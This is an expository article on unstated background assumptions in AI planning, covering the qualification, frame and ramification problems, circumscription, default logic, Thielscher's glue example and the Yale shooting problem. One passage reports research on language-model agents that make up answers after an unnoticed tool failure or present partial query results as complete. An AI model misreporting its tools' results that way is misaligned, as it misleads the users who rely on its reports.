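# Unstated Background Assumptions in the Plans of AI Agents

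## Preconditions, plans and what they leave out

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions that should take an agent from its current situation to its goal. Every plan depends on more conditions than its maker lists. A delivery robot's route works only if the doors along it are unlocked, and a program that adds up last month's sales works only if the sales file still has its usual columns. The plan is unlikely to mention either condition, and on most days the omission does no harm.

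AI researchers ran into the difficulty early, when they tried to write down in logic what a robot has to know to act. The terms "qualification problem", "frame problem" and "ramification problem" come from that work and are still used. Many of today's agents learned their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written axioms, but they also go wrong when an unstated condition stops holding.

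### An action on paper

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a program or a person. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in the terms of the agent's model. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* illustrates this with a robot called Rob, which carries coffee and mail between four places. Rob's state consists of its location and four yes-or-no facts: whether Rob has coffee, whether a colleague called Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has the mail. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. None of them includes the charge in Rob's battery, so a planner that uses this model cannot allow for a flat battery.

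An action turns one state into another. The textbook defines it as a partial function from states to states. The function is partial because an agent cannot carry out every action in every state. For example, Rob cannot pick up coffee in the mail room. A precondition is a condition that must hold for an action to be possible or to have its usual effect. The effect is what the action changes. A goal, in the simplest case, is a condition that must hold in the final state.

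Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave these ideas a form that planners still use. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, planned for Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI. Its description of an action has three parts: the preconditions, a list of facts to delete from the model of the world, and a list of facts to add. Fikes and Nilsson's own example was a robot pushing an object from one place to another. Rowing a boat across a river looks like this in the same style:

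```
row(boat, near, far)
  precondition:  AT(boat, near), IN(robot, boat)
  delete:        AT(boat, near)
  add:           AT(boat, far)
```

To apply the action, the planner first checks that the preconditions follow from its current model. It then removes the facts on the delete list and adds those on the add list. All other facts stay the same, a convention that the textbook calls the STRIPS assumption. Suppose the goal is to have a parcel on the far bank. With two more actions of the same kind, the planner can form a plan to load the parcel, row, and unload it. It works through the three actions, finds the parcel on the far bank in the resulting model, and stops.

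Applying an operator during planning changes only the model. Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish the operator from the routine that makes the robot act. Once the planner has applied `row`, the boat is on the far bank in the model. Whether the real boat gets there depends on the river, the boat, the weather and many other conditions that the description omits.

### The rowboat

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program that solves it from the English text must already have some of that information. John McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, tried out the obvious rule: if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, something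 propels the boat to another point, and the things get out, then they will be at the second point. He called the rule too rigid to be true, since a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. One can amend the rule, but a critic can then raise another exception, such as McCarthy's example of a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

A circumstance that prevents an action or its usual effect is called a qualification. McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the general difficulty that real actions have too many preconditions, of too many kinds, for anyone to list in advance. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* restates the example in the form that people now quote. To use a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list of requirements, anyone can still think of another.

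The 1980 paper also describes a dunce who, when told the solution to the puzzle, objects that the boat might leak or lack oars. When the puzzler rules that out, he suggests a sea monster. The wording of the puzzle doesn't exclude any of these problems, yet ordinary people solve it without first ruling out sea monsters. McCarthy wanted programs to reason the same way, concluding that the boat is usable unless there is evidence of something wrong with it, and withdrawing the conclusion if such evidence appears. Logicians call this kind of conclusion a default, and McCarthy's method for drawing it is circumscription.

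*Reasoning About Action II*, by Ginsberg and Smith, identifies three obstacles to listing every qualification, using another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. It may be infeasible to write all the qualifications down, or to check them all each time one wants to drive. The system's language may also be unable to express some of them, as with Rob and the battery. Ginsberg and Smith proposed a method for writing and checking qualifications efficiently, but did not address those a system has no terms for. Faster computers help with the checking but do not give the system the concepts it lacks.

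The `row` action illustrates the qualification problem and two related problems. The qualification problem arises when a missing oar stops the boat even though both listed preconditions hold. The frame problem is that of stating, or working out, what an action leaves unchanged without going through every fact. For example, the boat can hold two people both before and after the crossing, but no one states this. The ramification problem is that of accounting for an action's indirect effects. A coat on the seat crosses the river with the boat, but the add list mentions only the boat, so a model that recorded the coat as being on the near bank is now wrong. The frame problem also has a wider sense in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes how Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor turned it into a question about how a mind finds what is relevant.

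The frame, qualification and ramification problems are not sharply separated. McCarthy thought in 1977 that the frame problem might turn out to be a special case of the qualification problem, though he had not carried out the reduction. Ginsberg and Smith pointed out that qualifications can also be hard to distinguish from ramifications. Suppose a car has a potato in its tailpipe, and its engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust. If turning the key does nothing, the potato is a qualification. If turning the key blows the potato out, the potato's removal is a ramification of starting the car. Both outcomes are consistent with the rule about blocked exhausts, so a planner needs further knowledge about cars and potatoes to tell which one to expect.

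### The boat that stays put and the boat that drifts

A background assumption is a condition that must hold for a plan to succeed but that the agent neither states nor checks. For example, the plan for the parcel will work only if the oars are sound, the landing stage on the far bank is still there when the boat arrives, and the parcel does not weigh the boat down so much that it runs aground. The first condition belongs with the qualification problem, the second concerns what stays the same, and the third concerns an indirect effect of loading the boat.

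Whether a condition is a background assumption depends on the agent. A rower who sets out without inspecting the oars is assuming they are sound, while one who inspects them first has made their condition part of the plan's checks. There is nothing wrong with having such assumptions, since most of them are true nearly all the time and a rower who tried to inspect everything would never set out.

Unstated assumptions can be in places where nobody would think to look for them. Under one of the textbook's rules, once the robot Rob has coffee, it keeps the coffee unless it delivers it. The textbook notes that this implies Rob cannot drop, drink or lose the coffee, and that nobody can steal it. If somebody does take the cup and Rob has no sensor to detect this, Rob still goes to Sam's office, performs the delivery action, and updates its model to show that Sam no longer wants coffee.

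If a robot tries to row across with an oar missing, the boat stays where it is. A robot that can check its position will find that something is wrong. It may not know what, but it can stop, look for an oar, or ask for help.

In the other crossing, the oars are fine and there is fog on the river. The robot rows as planned, but a current missing from its model turns the boat in a slow curve, and it lands downstream on the bank it started from. The robot then unloads the parcel. Unloading has the listed precondition that the boat is on the far bank, which holds in the model because the add list of `row` includes it. Even checking the preconditions doesn't catch the error, because the check compares the plan with the model and not with the river.

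The foggy crossing is a silent failure, because every action still runs and the agent gets no sign that it missed its goal. The stuck boat is a loud failure. A failure is loud when the failed condition leads to an observation that the agent actually makes. The importance of the missing condition has little to do with it, since the parcel fails to arrive in both cases. If the fog lifted and the robot had a camera and a reason to look up, the same current would produce a loud failure.

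Software fails in both ways too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) contrasts a database timeout that is reported to the user with a query that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". The paper's definition of silent failure covers a single exchange with a tool in which the call appears to succeed, the answer is not good enough for the task, and neither the agent nor the user is told. This differs slightly from missing a goal, because the incomplete list does no harm if the one record that mattered was among the first 1,000.

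Current agents seem to handle loud failures much better than silent ones. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents report a tool's failure honestly when they are told about it, and that made-up answers come largely from cases where the agent would have had to infer the failure itself. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) describes how an agent can then use a wrong but plausible value in its next call as if it were established fact. Later calls look normal but take the agent further from a solution.

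### Agents that come without a list

A learned policy has no written list of preconditions that someone can check for omissions, as a STRIPS-style planner does. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to its next action, and training adjusts it until its actions earn high reward in the training situations. The policy therefore depends on whatever happened to be true during training, whether or not anyone knows what that was.

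McCarthy had already allowed for knowledge of this kind. He wrote in 1977 that a ball player's habit of keeping an eye on the ball is part of the player's "program", and that it also exists as a sentence, so one player can pass the advice to another. A learned policy typically has such habits without any sentences that state them. When it meets situations that differ from those it trained on (a distribution shift), it may lose its skills, or it may keep them and pursue a goal its designers never intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

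A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. The agent can write a plan and, if asked, list its preconditions. But unless someone builds a check for those preconditions, the next command runs whether or not they are true. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) traces many of these agents' planning errors to the lack of any explicit representation of the problem.

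People's instructions are also incomplete. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) notes that real tasks often depend on unstated constraints in the context, while most tests of agents fully specify what counts as success. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old log files will probably not mention that auditors want to see some of them next week.

The old vocabulary may not fit these systems. The qualification problem troubled people who wrote axioms, and a system without axioms may have nothing that can be incomplete. Or the incompleteness may have moved from the list of preconditions into the training data and the prompt. A little evidence supports the second view. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 questions about the results of actions in small artificial worlds of blocks, crates and trucks, and found the models' errors closely related to the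 frame, ramification and qualification problems. Those models are now old, and the worlds were tiny, with every precondition fixed by their designers. A river or a company's file system has no such fixed set of preconditions. Do these old problems explain how present agents fail, and if so, what remedies follow?

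## Assuming that nothing prevents an action

The dunce in McCarthy's version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle brings up leaks and sea monsters after hearing the solution. Before that, he suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzler objects that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and the dunce replies that it doesn't rule one out. When the puzzler excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having two people row while the other four hang on to the outside of the boat.

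Programs usually receive the puzzle in a form that can't express such ideas. In a representation due to Saul Amarel, three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution begins 331, 220, 321, 300. McCarthy asked what justifies translating the English text into these digits. Deduction doesn't, because the text is consistent with a bridge upstream or a leak in the boat, and in either case the digits would no longer describe the problem. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence to the puzzle ruling out any other way across and any fault in the boat.

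### Why classical logic cannot express "unless something prevents it"

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that new information can add conclusions but never remove any. If a sentence q follows from a set of sentences A, it also follows from any set B that contains every sentence in A, because every sentence used in the proof is also in B. Suppose a program could prove from the text of the puzzle that the boat is usable. Adding the fact that the boat has a leak would leave that proof valid. Also adding that leaky boats are unusable would produce a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic.

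Adding an exception to a false rule can make it true but too weak to support a plan. TU Dresden's lecture slides *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) give a standard example. If all birds that are not abnormal fly, and Tweety is a bird, it doesn't follow that Tweety flies, because Tweety could be abnormal. Likewise, if a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, we can't conclude that a particular boat can cross until someone has proved that nothing prevents it. That proof has to cover the whole list of conditions, including those about oars, rowlocks and sea monsters. McCarthy conceded that, taken literally, such a rule seems to mean only that a tool is usable unless it isn't, but he valued it because it suggests forming a plan to use the tool.

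### Circumscription

The agent still needs a rule that lets it conclude that nothing prevents the crossing when the known facts don't imply an obstacle. Circumscription provides a general rule of this kind. Circumscribing a property means conjecturing that the only things that have it are those that must have it, given the facts. If the agent circumscribes the property of preventing the use of the boat, and the facts don't imply any obstacle, it can conclude that there is none and that the boat is usable.

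For this to work, the language has to treat obstacles as things one can talk about, such as "something wrong with the boat". McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike this, and challenged them to find another way to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". He also answered the objection that if a program may conjecture that there are no bridges because the puzzle doesn't mention any, it may conjecture that there are no oars for the same reason. He replied that common knowledge includes the rule that a boat is usable unless something is wrong with it. A lack of oars is one of the things that can be wrong, so a program that conjectures that nothing is wrong also conjectures that the boat has oars.

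In the formal definition, A(P) stands for the known facts, which mention a property P. A(Φ) is the same set of facts with another property Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P adds every sentence of this form, one for each Φ that the language can express:

```
[ A(Φ)  and  for every x: Φ(x) implies P(x) ]
        implies   for every x: P(x) implies Φ(x)
```

In words, if Φ fits the facts as well as P does, and everything with property Φ also has property P, then only things with property Φ have property P. For example, suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and let Φ be the property of being A, B or C. Φ fits the facts, and everything that has it is a block, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, Φ no longer fits, and we can no longer conclude that there are only three blocks. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in a monotonic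 logic.

Circumscription doesn't determine which of several alternatives is true. For example, if the only fact is that A is a block or B is a block, it implies only that either A is the only block or B is.

One can also describe the method using models instead of the formula. In logic, a model of some sentences is a possible state of affairs in which all of them are true. Two models may contain the same objects and differ only in which of them have property P. If the objects with P in one model are only some of those with P in the other, the first model is smaller. A model is minimal if no other model of the sentences is smaller. McCarthy proved that every conclusion obtained by circumscribing P is true in all the minimal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarizes his proposal as a rule that a reasoner may believe whatever is true in all minimal models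 of its information.

By convention, a puzzle contains no relevant objects beyond those that its text and common sense supply, so circumscription works there as a rule of inference. McCarthy added that someone who met six such people at a real river would treat the result of circumscription as a hypothesis. He preferred such a hypothesis to a probability, partly because people settle on the normal reading before they think of possibilities, such as a sea monster, that they could assign probabilities to.

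### Default rules

Raymond Reiter developed a different way of drawing the same sort of conclusion. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. His rules have the form

```
α : β
-----
  γ
```

and mean that if α is true, and β is consistent with what the reasoner believes, the reasoner may conclude γ. For a boat, α would be "this is a boat", and both β and γ would be "this boat is usable". An extension is a set of beliefs that results from applying as many of the rules as possible. When two rules conflict there can be several extensions, and a cautious reasoner accepts only what is in all of them.

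Ginsberg and Smith describe how the default approach handles the potato in the tailpipe. A single predicate, `disabled`, stands for all the qualifications on starting the car. One axiom gives the usual effect of starting a car that is not disabled, and others list circumstances that disable it. A default rule lets the driver conclude that the car is not disabled whenever that is consistent with the facts, so the driver doesn't have to consider a potato unless there is evidence of one.

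McCarthy considered the default reasoning in many programs less general than circumscription. If a program assumes by default that blocks are not on top of each other, it can conclude for each block separately that the block is not on block A, but it can't conclude that there are no blocks on A. Circumscription allows this general conclusion.

### Robbie and the glue

Circumscribing the obstacles works for a single action but fails when one action creates the obstacle to another. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* works through an example in the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a robot, here called Robbie, uses a gripper to stack toy blocks on a table.

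In the usual version of this world, Robbie can move a block if nothing is on top of the block or its destination. Suppose Robbie tries to move a block that meets these conditions and fails, perhaps because the gripper is stuck. The failure contradicts the axiom, so a program that holds the axiom has no consistent way to record what happened. Thielscher therefore adds two abnormality terms, written `Ab`:

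```
In situation s, robot r can move block u from v onto w exactly when
   u is on v, and both u and w are clear
   w is neither u nor v
   ¬Ab(u is movable, s)
   ¬Ab(r's gripper works, s)
```

The first two conditions are the ordinary preconditions, and "clear" means that nothing is on top. The symbol ¬ means "not", and `Ab(u is movable, s)` means that for some abnormal reason u can't be moved in situation s. The last condition does the same for the gripper. The axiom doesn't list every possible cause of either abnormality, so it can be short and still allow for obstacles that nobody has thought of.

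Robbie then assumes that as little as possible is abnormal. Thielscher compares models a little more freely than above, letting everything besides `Ab` differ between them. Otherwise, a model in which the block is free and the move possible could never be preferred to one in which the block is stuck and the move impossible. If A is on the table and nothing is on A or B, it follows that Robbie can move A onto B. A further axiom makes any block with glue under it abnormally immovable. The conclusion that A can move still follows, but only until Robbie learns that there is glue under A.

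Next, give Robbie some glue and a second action:

```
In situation s, robot r can glue block x to the table exactly when
   r has glue, and x is clear and on the table
   ¬Ab(x is movable, s)
   ¬Ab(r's gripper works, s)
   ¬Ab(the glue is usable, s)
```

If gluing x to the table is possible, x sticks to the table as a result. Let S0 be the initial situation and S1 the situation after Robbie tries to glue A to the table. Nothing in S0 suggests a problem, so anyone would expect Robbie to be able to move A or glue it in S0, and to be unable to move it in S1.

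None of these predictions follows. Some abnormality is unavoidable, because if everything is normal in S0 then the gluing works, and A is immovable in S1. But a single abnormality in S0 would stop the gluing and so make the one in S1 unnecessary. Four models come out as minimal, each with only one abnormality:

| The only abnormality | Can Robbie move A in S0? | Can Robbie glue A in S0? | Can Robbie move A in S1? |
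|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable in S1 (intended) | yes | yes | no |
| A is immovable in S0 | no | no | yes |
| The gripper is out of order in S0 | no | no | yes |
| The glue is unusable in S0 | yes | no | yes |

The last three are anomalous models, in which Robbie cannot glue the block. They are as minimal as the intended one, because none of the four abnormalities includes another. Robbie may believe only what is true in every minimal model, and no single action is possible in all four. So even a robot with no reason to expect trouble can't conclude that any particular action is possible.

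In *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, Thielscher (1996) gives the example of someone who puts a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. One expects the potato to go in and the engine to stay off. But minimizing abnormality also permits a model in which the potato is unexpectedly too heavy to lift, so the tailpipe stays clear and the engine starts.

### Assuming away only what has no cause

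In the intended model, A won't move because of the glue, whereas in the anomalous models a gripper breaks or the glue goes bad only because this avoids a later abnormality. Simple minimization does not account for this difference. The Yale shooting problem, found at about the same time in work on the frame problem, has the same cause.

Thielscher fixes this by assuming away only abnormalities that have no cause. He makes each abnormality a fluent, a fact that can change from one situation to the next, like the position of a block. By default, nothing is abnormal at the start. An action can then make something abnormal as an indirect effect. For example, gluing a block makes it stick to the table, and sticking to the table makes it immovable. The abnormality lasts until something ends it. If Robbie glues A and then moves other blocks around for a while, A is still immovable, as should be expected.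 Outside causes can also make things abnormal at any moment, as when a gripper jams, but a second default assumption is that they don't.

In Reiter's notation, and slightly simplified, the two defaults are:

```
: ¬Ab(x, S0)          : ¬ExogCaused(Ab(x), s)
------------          -----------------------
 ¬Ab(x, S0)            ¬ExogCaused(Ab(x), s)
```

`ExogCaused` marks an abnormality that arises from outside in situation s. Each rule has nothing before the colon, so it applies whenever its conclusion is consistent with the rest. In the glue example, both defaults apply everywhere. The block, gripper and glue are all normal in S0, so Robbie can move A and can glue it. Gluing A then makes it immovable in S1 through the ordinary rules of cause and effect. Neither default covers that abnormality, so assuming a broken gripper to avoid it gains nothing. Thielscher proved that the theory has exactly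 one extension, which contains all three expected predictions.

This solution to the qualification problem works only if the ramification problem and the frame problem have already been solved. To work out that gluing makes A immovable, a program must be able to derive indirect effects and know that other facts stay as they were.

Yoav Shoham had proposed another way to get rid of the anomalous models, called chronological ignorance. It assumes abnormalities away in order of time, earliest first. Causes come before their effects, so the method correctly prefers a working gripper in S0 to a movable block in S1. But it can go wrong when an action's outcome is uncertain. In an example that Thielscher credits to Erik Sandewall, a driver parks in a neighbourhood where someone is known to put potatoes in tailpipes. After a wait, there may be a potato in the pipe. Chronological ignorance rules out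 any abnormality that the facts don't prove, so it predicts that the car will start. Under Thielscher's rules, the potato is a possible effect of waiting, and the defaults can't remove it. The driver may assume that the car will start now, but not that it will start after the wait.

Thielscher makes the same point with glue that may dry out in the air. If Robbie plans to use the glue later, leaving it open would be unwise, even though it might stay usable. An agent can reasonably rely on a default that has no evidence against it, but not on one that its own plan has put in doubt. The repaired theory distinguishes the two cases.

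Thielscher credits Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering the anomalous models. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) had also put causal connections between actions and changes into the axioms, and reported that simple forms of circumscription then solve both the frame problem and the qualification problem. According to Thielscher, however, Lifschitz applied circumscription there to strict preconditions, which an agent has to establish before it acts. This use of circumscription does not cover the obstacles an agent should be free to ignore.

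### Actions that cannot start and actions that go wrong

An agent can't move a block that is glued down. Thielscher calls this a strong qualification, following earlier work by Michael Gelfond, Lifschitz and Arkady Rabinov. With a weak qualification, the agent can perform the action but doesn't get the usual result. For example, Robbie picks up a slippery block, but it slides out of the gripper and lands on the table before reaching its destination.

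The two kinds belong in different parts of the theory. A strong qualification appears in the axiom that gives the conditions under which an action is possible, as in the axioms for moving and gluing. A weak qualification appears in the axiom that gives the action's effects. For a block that starts on top of another block, the revised axiom for moving has two branches:

```
If the move is possible and u is transportable:      u ends up on w.
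If the move is possible and u is not transportable:  u ends up on the table.
```

Suppose Robbie moves block A from B to C and has no reason to think that A is slippery. By default A is transportable, so Robbie concludes that A is now on C. If Robbie then looks and sees that A isn't there, Robbie can deduce that A was not transportable and is lying on the table, even without having seen where it fell. If Robbie doesn't look, Robbie will still believe that A is on C and may plan the next move using that belief.

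Weak qualifications therefore matter most for silent failure. A missing oar is a strong qualification, and a robot that tries to row without it finds that it can't. The current in the fog is a weak qualification. The robot can still row, so checking that it rowed would not reveal a problem. To discover the failure, the robot has to check the effect of rowing, in this case which bank it is on. The same goes for a database query that returns only some of the records.

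Whether a qualification is strong or weak depends on how one describes the action. A potato in the tailpipe makes it impossible to start the engine, so it is a strong qualification of that action. If the action is "turn the key", the potato is a weak qualification, because the driver can still turn the key but has to listen to find out whether the engine started. Agents that act by issuing commands mostly face weak qualifications, because they can nearly always issue the command, even when it doesn't have the intended effect.

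Thielscher also distinguishes accidents, which are failures that don't normally recur, as when a block that isn't slippery slips once. An abnormality persists by default, so an agent that attributes a failure to one should expect the action to fail again, while an agent that attributes it to an accident can repeat the action. Thielscher lets the designer rank these explanations. Robbie treats the first drop of a block as an accident and tries again, but after a second drop concludes that the block is not transportable. To express this, Thielscher had to rank sets of defaults, because a ranking of single defaults can't place one accident above a slippery block but two accidents below it.

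Some failures fit none of the listed causes. In Thielscher's example, an engine won't start, but then starts after the driver has only waited. Neither a flat battery nor a blocked tailpipe can explain this, because abnormalities persist and waiting has no effect in the example. Thielscher calls such a failure miraculous. The theory allows a miracle only when no combination of known abnormalities fits the observations, and it attaches the miracle to the particular sequence of actions instead of to a fact about the car. This keeps the theory consistent when its list of causes is incomplete, but does not explain why the engine failed to start.

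### A narrower reading of the problem

Ginsberg and Smith had a different complaint about defaults, that the rules for when an action is disabled become unmanageable. For example, one rule is that a block can't be moved to a place that another block occupies. But if a bar joins blocks A and B like a dumbbell, moving A to B's place also moves B away, so the rule needs an exception. If a third block, C, stands where B would have to go, the move fails again, and the exception needs its own exception. The number of disabling facts also grows quickly, because each of n separate blocks has n − 1 places it can't go, which makes n(n − 1) facts in all.

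Their alternative starts from general constraints on the world, such as that no two objects can be in the same place at the same time. The program works out the result of the action as though these constraints couldn't block it, then looks for violations. If it finds one, the action is qualified. For the dumbbell, B has already moved by the time the program checks, so it finds no violation unless C is in the way. Neither case needs a separate rule. Ginsberg and Smith found that checking an unqualified action this way takes essentially no longer than working out its result.

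Lin and Reiter also studied preconditions that follow from constraints. Thielscher objects that this narrows the problem to something McCarthy didn't mean. These are still ordinary preconditions, which must provably hold in a correct plan, while McCarthy's problem concerned conditions that an agent may assume without proof. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) also treats deriving hidden preconditions from constraints as only a special case of McCarthy's problem, though it credits Ginsberg and Smith with formalizing the original problem.

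The objection is right about what the constraints cover, but slightly unfair to Ginsberg and Smith. They describe the problem much as McCarthy did, and their procedure also makes assumptions without proof. If the program's facts don't mention a blocked exhaust, starting the car violates no constraint, so the program treats the action as possible. It has assumed that there is no potato in the exhaust, though it has no default rule about potatoes.

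### Which abnormalities to consider

All these methods let an agent conclude that there is no obstacle because it knows of none. That conclusion is only as reliable as the search for obstacles that came before it. In one of his examples, McCarthy lists three things that can prevent a program from moving a block: one of the objects is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block is too heavy. Circumscription then yields the conjecture that nothing else can. He remarked that whether this is true depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements. The program would also need domain-specific rules of thumb, which circumscription doesn't provide, for deciding what to circumscribe and when to take a conclusion back.

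The choice of terms matters too. McCarthy compared it to choosing a coordinate system in physics, except that here the choice can change the conclusions. The same facts about blocks can lead to different conclusions depending on whether the axioms use "on" or "above".

Thielscher said that he had dealt only with how to represent the problem. Charles Elkan had pointed out that there is also a computational problem, because an agent should be able to reason without even considering most of the things that could go wrong. The agent could use a single term, `Norm`, to mean that nothing abnormal affects the action, and assume `Norm` by default. But a default applies only if it is consistent with everything else the agent believes, so a standard theorem prover still has to rule out every abnormality the term covers. Thielscher suggested that a solution would need a different kind of computation,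 probably a parallel one, that ignores each constraint until some piece of information activates it, but he didn't build one.

The formal theories also give an agent no way to decide which condition to inspect before it acts. Thielscher's rankings help Robbie explain a failure after it happens. They order abnormalities by how likely they are, not by how much harm they would do or how easy they would be to check. A rower who glances at the oars but not at the rowlocks is judging which condition is worth checking.

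Language models can assume too many obstacles rather than too few. When Wu and Liu gave models a full description of an artificial world, the models sometimes invented extra preconditions and then judged a possible action to be impossible. They also sometimes failed to notice that all the stated preconditions held.

*ABD* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses the abnormality predicate directly. The model receives a default theory and several small worlds, and has to write a formula that picks out the abnormal objects. One example has six worlds, in which every fact is known, and four predicates for building the formula. This tests whether a model can find the right exception when someone else has chosen the vocabulary and listed the facts. An agent planning to cross a real river would first have to realize that the rowlocks might matter.

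## Assuming that everything else stays the same

A rower who inspects the oars in the morning and sets out at noon assumes that they haven't changed in between. People make such assumptions all the time without noticing. A program that reasons in classical logic needs them written down. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out how many statements this takes, and they called the difficulty the frame problem.

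### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two rules:

```
after Paint(x, c):  x has colour c
after Move(x, p):   x is at position p
```

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules for what painting and moving do. Under those rules, A is blue immediately after it is painted, but moving it could change its colour.

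The obvious repair is to state what each action leaves alone. Logicians call these statements frame axioms:

```
after Move(x, p):   x has whatever colour it had before
after Paint(x, c):  x is wherever it was before
```

Two actions and two properties make four pairs. The original rules cover two of them, and the other two need frame axioms. In general, M actions and N properties make MN pairs, and since most actions affect few properties, almost all pairs need an axiom. For example, with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, if each action changes five properties, the designer has to write 100,000 − 500 = 99,500 frame axioms.

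Some of these axioms will also be false as they stand. Moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, so the axiom that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged needs an exception, and probably others that nobody has thought of.

People seem to rely instead on one general assumption, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. AI researchers call this the commonsense law of inertia. The STRIPS planner builds the law into its procedure by keeping every fact that an action doesn't delete. But the law is a default with an open-ended set of exceptions, so classical logic can't express it.

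### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy tried to state the law using abnormality. A fact persists through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action, and circumscription minimizes the abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a short story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. In the story, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who is alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a loaded gun kills the person, and facts persist unless they are abnormal.

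Two different outcomes are consistent with these axioms and have as little abnormality as possible:

| | Intended outcome | Rival outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | gun loaded, person alive | gun loaded, person alive |
| After waiting | gun loaded, person alive | gun unloaded, person alive |
| After shooting | person dead | person alive |
| The only abnormality | shooting ends the person's life | waiting unloads the gun |

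The program has no basis for choosing the first outcome, so it can't conclude that the person dies. Robbie had the same problem with the glue.

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics they had examined were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. Lifschitz argues in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that they had not shown this for the frame default, a rule that Reiter proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if a fact holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, the reasoner may conclude that it does. Hanks and McDermott had restated their example with a different default, which assumes that things are not abnormal. Nobody had tried Reiter's rule on a specific domain by 1987, when researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog work much like Reiter's defaults. This later made it possible to run the frame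 default on a computer. In one of Lifschitz's examples, Alice is in a room and Bob enters. A Prolog program with three facts and three rules correctly derives that both are now in the room.

The frame default works on the Yale story if the rules for effects run only from cause to effect, as they do in Prolog. If "shooting a loaded gun kills" is an ordinary implication, a program can also use it backwards. It can assume that the person stays alive, deduce that the gun wasn't loaded, and so reach the rival outcome. With a one-way rule, it can't make that deduction, so the gun stays loaded by default and the person dies.

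### Listing everything that can change a fact

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no defaults. For each property, the designer writes one successor state axiom, which gives every way in which the property can become true or stop being true. If F is the property, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s, then whenever a is possible in s:

```
F(do(a, s))  exactly when  Makes(a, s)  or  ( F(s) and not Ends(a, s) )
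```

Here `Makes` stands for all the conditions under which the action makes F true, and `Ends` for all those under which it makes F false. For colour, in the painting example, this becomes:

```
x has colour c after action a   exactly when
     a is Paint(x, c)
  or x had colour c before, and a is not Paint(x, d) for any other colour d
```

Painting A blue makes it blue, and it stays blue until it is painted another colour. Moving A therefore leaves its colour unchanged. The designer needs only one such axiom for each of the N properties, and doesn't have to mention the many actions that don't affect that property.

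The saving comes from the words "exactly when", which state that the list of causes is complete. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) presents a related method, which also deduces that things haven't changed. Its subtitle restricts the method to worlds with "fully specified actions". Suppose the designer forgets that moving A into a pot of paint changes its colour. When someone does this, the program proves that A has kept its colour. If a camera then shows a different colour, the program's beliefs contradict each other, whereas a default conclusion would have been withdrawn.

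The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as more or less solved, which is right for a designer who can list everything that changes each property. But an agent at a real river has no such list. If its axiom for the boat's position includes only rowing as a cause of change, the agent will conclude that an untied boat is still where it left it.

### The bomb on the wagon

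Philosophers asked more broadly how an agent can find the consequences that matter without going through all the others. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett describes a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still listing thousands of implications to ignore when its bomb goes off.

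Dennett traces R1's failure to the assumption that an action changes only what its definition mentions. The bomb moves with the wagon as an indirect effect, so R1 has what logicians would call the ramification problem. R1D1 and R2D1 fail because examining every fact takes too long, even if only to dismiss it. Dennett adds that better knowledge wouldn't help them. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the moving wagon, it would still have to find that number among all the others in time.

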